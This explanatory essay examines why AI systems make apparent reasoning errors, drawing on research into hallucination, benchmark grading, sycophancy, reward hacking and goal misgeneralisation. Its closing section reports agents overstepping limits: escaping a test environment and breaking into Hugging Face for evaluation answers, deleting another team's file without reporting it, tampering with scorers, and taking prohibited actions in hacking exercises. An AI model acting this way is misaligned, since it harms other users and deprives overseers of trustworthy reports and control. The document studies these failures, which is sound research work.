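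### Bad data, weak models and borrowed mistakes

Training can also lead to false outputs without any bad reasoning. If the clinic's records list healthy patients as sick, the system will learn too high a rate of disease, even if it reasons correctly from those records. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls such cases "garbage in, garbage out". An unrepresentative sample can also produce a false belief without a reasoning error, as it did in the transplanted system.

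Some models are too simple to learn the right rule from any data. The trigram model, a standard tool of the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. Kalai and colleagues give the example "She lost it and was completely out of", which should continue "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He", which should continue "his mind". The model can use only the words "out of", so it treats both sentences alike. If they are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong, however much text it is trained on.

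The language model DeepSeek-V3 showed a milder version of the problem. When Kalai and colleagues asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models receive text in chunks called tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D.

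Human text also contains mistakes, and a model in pre-training gets a lower loss by predicting them. Since 60% of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists put the chance of cancer between 80% and 90%, a model trained to predict their answers would minimize its loss by giving that range a probability of 60%. A model that worked out the correct answer and predicted that the doctors would give it would have a higher loss.

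*We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that rationality in language models is incidental and brittle, because a model that is imitating a careful reasoner may start to imitate something else. The essay gives the example of a model trained on records of chess games, which gets the same reward whether the player it imitates wins or loses, so pre-training favours the likely move over the best one. One commenter replies that text often gives the result of someone's reasoning without the working, so a model has to find some way to predict the result, which need not be an imitation of anybody. The essay dates from the time of GPT-4 and fits current models less well because their developers now follow pre-training with much more reinforcement learning.

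Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi trace the biases of learned systems to human data, and those of rule-based systems to the people who wrote the rules. This account leaves out errors from shortcuts and weak models, which can occur even when all the data are accurate.

### Tests, old and new

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. One such task is decoding a simple cipher, which only requires shifting each letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden message was a probable sequence of words, and 13% when it was an improbable one. A system that relied only on the shifting rule would have scored the same on both.

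In 2024 Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven language models a set of classic reasoning problems from psychology. The models made many mistakes, but often not the ones people make, and a model often gave a different answer when asked the same question again. If the models had simply learned fallacies from human text, their mistakes should have been more like people's.

These results come from old models. Claude has since helped a mathematician to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the more informative tests now involve long pieces of work. Epoch AI, a research group, has tried giving models some of its own work. In an October 2026 round, it set six models 11 realistic tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied Epoch's standards for its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026)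 reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

One of the failures is a clear reasoning error. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other language models, and it set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. But a model that runs out of tokens returns no answer whether or not it is capable, so the evidence was about equally likely under either hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, it should have left the odds roughly unchanged.

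Other failures in the same study are harder to classify. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 put too much information in it, which may reflect bad taste rather than bad inference. Epoch's next round included newer models, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points above GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, which is a fault in weighing evidence.

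Trehan and Chopra (2026) saw similar problems when they had a chain of six AI agents try to write machine learning papers without human help. Three of four attempts failed. The agents reverted to defaults that were common in their training data, and declared success despite obvious failure. Four attempts are too few to say how common such faults are. But McCoy and colleagues' account predicts a tendency to favour familiar defaults, and these agents showed it in work far more complicated than decoding a cipher.

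Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that call for judgement. Training may be part of the reason. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can catch many bad steps, so the reward can be withheld. No such check exists for deciding whether an empty result is a discovery or comes from a mistake in the set-up.

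### Why a well-trained model invents facts

Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training would lead language models to produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, even if every sentence in the training data were true.

A model can state a false birthday even though its probabilities break no norm of belief. Most people's birthdays appear in the training text rarely or never, and a name doesn't reveal the date. After the words "her birthday is", real text continues with a date, so the model gets its lowest loss by spreading its probability over all the possible dates, which is also what the evidence supports. But when the model generates text, it draws one of those dates and states it as fact, which is wrong 364 times in 365. The fault is in asserting a date that has a probability of only 1/365.

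The general proof compares generating statements with judging them. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. They use the model as the judge, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors). They then prove that

rate of false outputs ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

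The term δ measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the statements it judges valid with how often those statements occur in the training distribution. Where facts follow no pattern, the judge misclassifies almost half of the statements it has not seen, and the bound on false outputs approaches 100%. Birthdays have few valid answers and hundreds of wrong ones, so the second term is small. Cross-entropy training also tends to keep δ small, because if δ were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce the loss.

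For arbitrary facts, the result has a simpler form based on Alan Turing's estimator. The share of items that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never hallucinates. But it fails to match the distribution of human text, which is the objective of pre-training.

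How much this has to do with truth depends on the definitions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, has no notion of truth. Under that version's definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is a true discovery. Kalai and colleagues get closer to the ordinary meaning of hallucination by assuming that the training text contains only valid statements.

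### How grading rewards guessing

After pre-training, developers train models further, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think that this has only partly worked because of how the field grades its models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model's expected score for answering is therefore its chance of being right, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever that chance is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of about 1/365.

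Suppose two models have each learned the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and gets a quarter of them right, so it scores 70 and ranks higher, although it has also given its users 30 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

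Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. They choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of answering is then

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if c is greater than t. This is the clinic's treatment threshold in another form, with a benefit of 1 for a correct answer and a harm of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one.

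| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 30% confidence | At 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6 | −3 | −1 | +0.5 |

The paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 1, the guessing model from the example would score 70 − 30 = 40, and the model that abstained would still score 60.

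The arithmetic proves that guessing is the best way to take such tests, but not that the tests cause models to guess. The survey of benchmarks covers how developers compare finished models, and a developer could train with penalties for errors and still report plain accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also cite work in which training on human preferences reduced some kinds of hallucination. Their claim that the tests cause guessing is plausible, because developers compete on these benchmarks, but it needs evidence about how models are trained as well as how they are scored.

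### A reasoning error or good play?

If a system calculates that it has a 1/365 chance of being right, and answers because a wrong answer is not penalized, it has chosen the act with the higher expected score. It has made no reasoning error. The fault is in the score, which is a misspecified objective.

That diagnosis is right only if the low probability appears somewhere in the system's calculations and the decision to answer depends on the expected reward. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, all wrong. Given that instruction, not answering would have been better, at least for the user. Perhaps training had left the model with a habit of answering that persisted even when answering was no longer the better choice. Such a habit may have begun as a good strategy, but it is a failure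 of practical rationality in a system whose objective is now to do what the user asks.

Training may also make a system's confidence less accurate. A system is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% are right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. If a system is 95% confident on questions that it gets right 60% of the time, its confidence implies an average gain of half a point per answer, but it actually loses 3 points on average. Changing the penalty would not fix this, because the error is in the system's estimate of its own accuracy.

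An experimenter can separate these cases by stating different thresholds t in the prompt. A sound guesser should answer everything at t = 0 and abstain more as t rises, and its accuracy on the questions it answers should stay above t. A system with a fixed habit would answer just as often at every threshold. An overconfident system might abstain more as t rises, but its accuracy on the questions it answers would fall below t. Kalai and colleagues propose auditing models this way and call the desired result behavioural calibration. They leave open whether existing models have it.

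### Sycophancy as faulty updating

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of sound judgement. A common explanation is that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings rewards agreement. On this explanation, a sycophantic model is reasoning well about how to get approval.

But an opinion is also evidence, so some updating may be justified. Suppose that a model assigns answer A nine times the probability of answer B, and the user says "I think it's B". By Bayes' rule, the model should switch to B only if the user would be more than nine times as likely to say this when B is true as when A is true. That might hold for an expert, but not for a stranger with a hunch. Researchers measuring sycophancy therefore have to separate reasonable updating from any excess.

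*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) does this by checking a model's probabilities against one another. The model is asked for the probability of an outcome, the probability of some evidence if the outcome occurs and if it does not, and the probability of the outcome given the evidence. The last figure can be calculated from the others using Bayes' rule, so the check does not require knowing the correct answers. The questions concern how conversations will end, whether actions are moral and what various cultures find acceptable.

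The models' stated probabilities were inconsistent even before anyone offered an opinion. The typical gap between the stated probability and the one that Bayes' rule required was about 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 for Mistral 7B. These are small or older models, and the figures are what they reported when asked, not measurements of their internal states. A gap also does not show which figure is wrong. Still, a person whose stated probabilities were this inconsistent would not be reasoning well about them.

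Atwell and colleagues then added an opinion, attributing it either to a named third party or to the user. The third party serves as a control, because "I believe" is no more informative than "Emma believes" when the model has no information about either person. All the models shifted further towards the opinion when it was the user's. For Llama 3.2 3B, the extra shift was 0.624 in log odds, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 65%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it was 0.069, enough to turn 50% into about 52%.

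This shift does not always make the final answer worse. Sycophancy increased a model's error when the model had already moved too far toward the opinion, but usually brought it closer to the Bayesian answer when it had not moved far enough. Atwell and colleagues describe this improvement as being right for the wrong reason. A test that scored only the final probability would miss the problem.

They also tried to remove the fault by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on 600 of its own most consistent answers. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but the effect of a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.657. The model had largely stopped favouring the user, but it now deferred to third parties as well.

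Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested more recent models: GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added a claim for a wrong option, varying who made the claim. Models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and much more often again when it came from a credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. They followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's.

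In another experiment, the model was told either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. In both cases, it was also told that its score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief had about the same effect either way, whereas a system that agrees in order to please should agree less when the user cannot see the answer. This is evidence against the idea that the model works out who will see its answer and flatters them. It does not rule out approval as the origin of the behaviour, because a habit that began with approval could continue without an audience.

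Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is a failure of a generally useful process. The model revises its answers in light of new information, but relies too heavily on what the user says. They also looked for this process in two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Using only examples of sycophancy, they found the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to it and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general abilities stayed about the same, but the models also became less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of updating on reliable sources, they found about a third of the same weights. Repeating the sycophancy search with fresh examples recovered 70–85% of them, so sycophancy and updating on reliable sources overlap but are not identical.

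A model that rarely gives in to users may be stubborn instead of discerning. Shapira and colleagues compared models on a set of questions that each came with a suggested answer. In half of them, the model's first answer had been wrong and the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also ignored most of the good advice.

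If this account is right, two of the diagnoses can apply to the same system at different stages. During training, ratings that reward agreement are a misspecified objective. They may leave the trained model with a bad rule of inference, so that it treats a user's hunch as strong evidence even when nobody is rewarding agreement.

A chatbot's user can end up with false beliefs through no fault of their own. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a user who shares a hypothesis with a chatbot and asks for more evidence. The chatbot picks examples that fit the hypothesis, and the user updates by Bayes' rule as if the examples were independent. The user becomes more confident without learning anything about whether the hypothesis is true.

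### Competence and performance

One objection is that none of these lapses proves bad reasoning. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, their use of it on particular occasions. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Likewise, a language model may be able to solve a reasoning problem but fail because of the wording, a shortage of tokens or a misleading example.

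A commenter on the LessWrong essay makes this case by comparing the model to a broken machine. The machine doesn't do its job, but it makes sense to say it still has the capability, because repairing it is much easier than building one from nothing. The essayist replies that rationality which comes and goes is brittle, and that the times it is missing matter too. Both points can be true. A patient who gets the wrong treatment is no better off because the system could have reasoned correctly, but a developer who has to fix the system needs to know whether it could.

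An experimenter can test whether a model lacks the competence to solve a problem or only failed to use it by changing how the problem is presented while keeping the weights fixed. Gigerenzer's doctors did better when the problem used counts of people instead of percentages, which suggests that they could reason about it once they had it in a usable form. An experimenter could give a model the same disease problem in both formats, or give it room to write out its steps. If the error then disappears on a wide range of new problems, the model had the competence. The new prompt must not supply the missing rule, however, because a model that succeeds only after reading "remember to multiply by the prevalence" may have lacked that rule.

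It also helps to vary something that the correct rule ignores, such as how likely a message is. The cipher's shifting rule was equally hard to apply to likely and unlikely messages, yet GPT-4's accuracy was 51% on likely ones and 13% on unlikely ones, which is awkward for the performance view. Perhaps the model knew the rule and a pull towards familiar text interfered, or it may never have fully learned the rule and guessed the rest from what messages usually say. If reducing the pull, perhaps by asking for one letter at a time, raised both scores to the same high level, that would favour the first explanation.

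Retraining gives weaker evidence, because a few hundred examples can remove an error by changing a model's habits, without showing that it could reason soundly all along. For example, Llama 3.2 1B learned from 600 examples to treat users and third parties more alike, but in the process it became far more deferential to third parties.

Looking inside the model could provide stronger evidence. If researchers found that a model computes the correct probability but a later step overrides it, they could switch off that step and test whether the model then answers correctly on problems they had not used to find the step. Shapira and colleagues' intervention was of this kind, but it weakened good updating as well as bad, so it did not reveal an intact ability to tell the two apart.

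A simple behavioural test would be a first step towards explaining GPT-6 Astra's mistake about the token budget. An experimenter could show Astra the same results in a fresh session, without mentioning the budget as a possible problem, and ask what might explain the empty answers. If Astra regularly named the token limit, and also found the faults in other set-ups, it would have the competence to recognise the mistake but have failed to use it in its own experiment. If it kept drawing conclusions about the tested models' abilities, even with time to think and the settings visible, the better explanation would be that it had not learned to make the inference.

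## The view that the system reasons well towards the wrong objective

Behaviour that looks like a reasoning error can turn out to be skilful once we know what training rewarded. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The agent found an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

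People who favour this view think that much apparent irrationality in machines is like this, absurd by the intended objective but close to the best available by the objective the system actually learned. Hitting targets just as they reappear takes accurate prediction and control, which a system that reasoned badly would struggle to achieve. But beating human players doesn't show that circling was the best possible strategy, and some of the crashes may have been clumsiness.

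Google DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a case of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which policy is best, unless it is "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer gives each position on the course a fixed number, such as the distance covered, and rewards only changes in that number. A boat that moves from 40 to 60 gains 20 points and loses them if it goes back, so a full circle earns nothing, whereas CoastRunners awards points for the same targets on every lap.

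### Language models and the standards people apply to them

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi make a similar argument about language models. They separate perceived irrationality, which may disappear once an observer learns the agent's goal, from behaviour that would be a poor choice whatever the goal. They use "generative rationality" to mean success at predicting the next token, which is what language models learn to do. Researchers then test the models for "epistemic rationality", for example by checking whether their answers are logically consistent. A model that completes a sentence with a popular misconception may be predicting text well and still fail such a test. Similarly, a model that flatters its users may be doing what their ratings rewarded, and one that invents a birthday may be maximising its expected score under a rule that does not penalise wrong answers.

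This view is most convincing for models that have only been pre-trained. Developers now also reward correct proofs and working code, so an invalid step in a proof is an error by the developers' standard as well as the logician's. The view also does not easily explain why GPT-6 Astra misread its empty results, unless Astra's objective was to have a finding to report.

A trained system also need not share the training goal, which is what the developers' algorithm optimises. It may pursue that goal, another one that happened to earn similar rewards, or nothing that deserves to be called a goal. So a system can acquire a wrong objective either because the developers reward the wrong thing, as in CoastRunners, or because they reward the right thing but the system learns to pursue something that accompanied it in training.

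### When the reward is wrong

Researchers use the terms "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" for failures like the CoastRunners one, in which the system satisfies the objective as written, or collects the reward, without achieving what the designers intended. These failures can also occur when people grade the system's behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It instead learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people rating it.

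*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a more serious example from health care, a screening system in use in 2019 that predicted patients' medical costs as a stand-in for how sick they were. Because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on Black patients, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The ratings would have been wrong even if the cost predictions had been perfect.

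It is very hard to write a reward that a system cannot game. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) studies pairs of reward functions, such as the one a designer writes and the one that captures what the designer wants. A pair is unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected total of one reward while lowering that of the other. If policies may choose actions at random, with any probabilities, then two rewards that do not rank all policies in the same order can be unhackable only if one of them is constant and so gives no guidance.

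A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. If two sums have different weights, some change in those frequencies will usually raise one and lower the other. At the clinic, treating everyone who tests positive instead of nobody raises the total for the system whose reward gives too little weight to harm, but it harms the patients overall. The theorem establishes only that such a change of policy exists, and training may never find it. If a system has a limited set of policies to choose from, there are useful pairs of reward functions that are unhackable, meaning that no available change of policy raises one total while lowering the other.

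### When the reward is right

In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns the wrong goal even though the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as competent pursuit of an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant learns Alice's taste in flights from her past bookings. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and it searches for weights that predict her choices. Alice's own weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant settles on +1, −5 and +2.

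| Occasion | Flight | Score by Alice's weights | Score by the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past booking | Direct, night, costs 7 | −10 | +9 |
| Past booking | One stop, night, costs 4 | −12 | +1 |
| Past booking | One stop, day, costs 8 | −13 | +3 |
| New booking | Direct, day, costs 4 | −4 | +4 |
| New booking | Direct, night, costs 9 | −12 | +11 |

Both sets of weights rank the direct flight first among the three past options, so the booking gives the assistant no reason to revise its weights. If Alice's next choice is between the two direct flights in the last rows, the assistant books the expensive night flight, which she would like less. It has made no arithmetic error, and nobody gave it false information.

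Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed the same thing in neural networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The player scores 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, each with a different layout, so it could not simply memorise a route.

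Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and got over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. In training, heading for the coin and heading for the end had always earned the same points, so training with the correct reward could not favour one over the other.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Their agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it collected coins only by bumping into them. A little variety in training prevented most of the problem. Langosco and colleagues saw a great improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues needed only to scatter the coins over the last fifth of the level.

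The exact wrong goal is harder to identify, since the agent might have been aiming for the right-hand side or for the wall. Langosco and colleagues used a training method with two networks, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, so the actor had apparently learned to move right. But the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to it. By the critic's estimates, carrying on through the wall was a mistake. That does not make the agent irrational, because the critic's estimates are used to train the actor and do not affect its choice of moves during play.

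### The line between a wrong goal and a capability failure

A system in a new situation may also stop working. Shah and colleagues compared the two kinds of failure in an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. The agent gained points for visiting the correct next sphere and lost points for visiting a wrong one. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which was a capability failure. When they gave it a partner that always went in a wrong order, the agent followed skilfully past every obstacle and kept losing points, doing far worse than an agent moving at random.

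| Fault | Is the training reward right? | Is the behaviour competent? | Reward earned while failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified objective | No | Yes | High |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Capability failure | It may be | No | Usually low |

Langosco and colleagues make "competent" precise by comparing two explanations of the path that a policy takes. One explanation is an agent, which pursues some reward function. The other is a device, which follows a fixed rule from observations to actions without any goal. Write τ for the path, R for a reward function and d for a device. Then

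P(τ given agents) = sum over R of P(τ given R) × P(R)

P(τ given devices) = sum over d of P(τ given d) × P(d)

A policy counts as a case of goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable given agents than given devices. Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. For a path that led directly to the goal's old position, they calculated a probability of over 99.9% that an agent had produced it. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was about 7%.

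They admit that the method has limited practical use. It requires a prior probability for every objective a system might have, and the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments. It also works poorly for groups of agents.

Shah and colleagues add that a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the system could do the intended task in the new situation but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. If a system headed confidently for the wrong place but was unable to reach the right one, they would call that a capability failure. They count a system as capable of a task if a better prompt or a little extra training would quickly get it to do the task well. They call this definition provisional because it is hard to say what a capability is in a neural network.

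Several of the examples could be reasoning errors instead. The agent with the spheres could observe its own rewards. If its goal was to follow its partner, it had no reason to care about the penalties. But if it was trying to visit the spheres in the right order, and followed its partner because it believed the partner was a reliable guide, it should have stopped following after the first few penalties. In that case it was ignoring its evidence, as the clinic's transplanted system would be if it disregarded thousands of follow-up reports.

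In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only half of them. This looks like competent pursuit of keys. But the agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying, and this behaviour looks more like the result of a mistake about the world.

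The distinction is weakest for systems that learn from labelled examples. Shah and colleagues mention a skin lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. They suggest that its learned goal was to detect rulers, but it seems at least as natural to say that it was trying to detect cancer and treated a ruler as evidence. Langosco and colleagues accept that capability and goal are hard to separate in such systems. The two are easier to separate in reinforcement learning, because they roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and understanding what it rewards.

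It can also be unclear whether the reward or the learning was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave this question open for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They suggest that its training consisted mostly of innocent questions, for which an informative answer was always right. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so the raters may have rewarded answers like this one.

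Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it strong for specification gaming but sparse and open to interpretation for goal misgeneralisation. Researchers had also built many of the examples of goal misgeneralisation on purpose, and such examples show that it can happen but not how often.

### Why better reasoning can make things worse

The difference between a reasoning error and a wrong objective matters most when developers improve a system's abilities. Ngo and colleagues imagine an agent that plans using a learned world model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a learned reward model, which estimates how good the result will be. The agent follows the plan with the highest estimated reward. If it fails because it predicts badly, a better world model will help. But if the reward model is biased, a better world model may do harm, because the agent will become more effective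 at reaching the wrong outcomes.

Suppose a CoastRunners agent gets 1,000 points for finishing the course. Circling the lagoon earns 1,200 points with perfect timing, but only 400 if the boat keeps missing the targets. An agent with poor timing earns more by racing, so it behaves as its designers hoped. Once its timing is good enough to earn more than 1,000 points by circling, it abandons the race, although its objective has not changed. A developer who had seen it finish hundreds of races would have had no warning.

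In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the faulty rewards and scored them on the true ones, mostly varying the size of the agents' networks. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

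In one of the traffic tasks, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The true objective was a short average commute, but the agent was rewarded for a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, while large ones stopped their cars on the ramp so that the traffic on the highway never had to slow down. Stopping can raise the average speed. For example, suppose 19 cars are on the highway at a speed of 30 and one is on the ramp. If the last car merges at 25 and slows the others to 27, the average is 26.9. If it stays on the ramp forever, the average is 28.5, but that car never completes its commute.

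In the other four cases, larger networks did not lower the true reward. Longer training did lower it in one of them, where a Riverraid reward put too little weight on flying smoothly. A second Riverraid reward rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and Pan and colleagues took the game's ordinary score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also raised their scores. The result for insulin depends on what counts as the true objective. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues scored them on cost because some patients cannot afford the safest treatment. A patient who could afford that treatment might think the larger networks did better.

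Pan and colleagues also found that the faulty and true rewards usually rose and fell together, even when training on the faulty one ended badly. A developer therefore can't rely on past agreement between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. But the networks were tiny by current standards, and the experiments do not show how often this happens in systems people use today.

### Cheating by current models

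Language-model agents now game their objectives in ordinary computer work. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. This was a resourceful way to get a high score, but it made the score useless as a measure of their ability.

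The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should not cross. For example, one agent had to free up space in storage that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

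| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's report. The results are evidence against a simple rule that more capable models cheat more, since GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available and has the lowest rate. Training probably affects how often a model cheats more than its general ability does.

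Cheating can do a lot of damage even when it is rare. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a warning from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that the consequences could grow with capability even if the rate of cheating stays constant. More capable models could cheat in ways that are more harmful and harder to detect. AISI uses a language model to look for cheating in its test records, and it treats its counts as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases.

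AISI's tests also produced behaviour that is hard to classify. In hacking exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took those actions anyway. If its objective was to complete the exercise, breaking the rules served that objective, and the concerns had no influence on what it did. But if the concerns expressed its own judgement about what to do, it acted against that judgement, like the person who keeps reading a mystery novel when they think they should be working.

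Training may favour some objectives over others. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if training covers 1,000 tasks of equal length, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in a thousandth of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can earn it throughout.

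In CoinRun, varied training removed the habit of running to the right because that habit stopped earning points. But it would not remove a goal that earns points everywhere, such as getting whatever the grader rewards. Some researchers have begun to measure how far models have learned this goal.

### Whether an objective can be irrational

The boat's objective differs from the one OpenAI intended. Circling a lagoon for points may also seem an irrational objective in itself.

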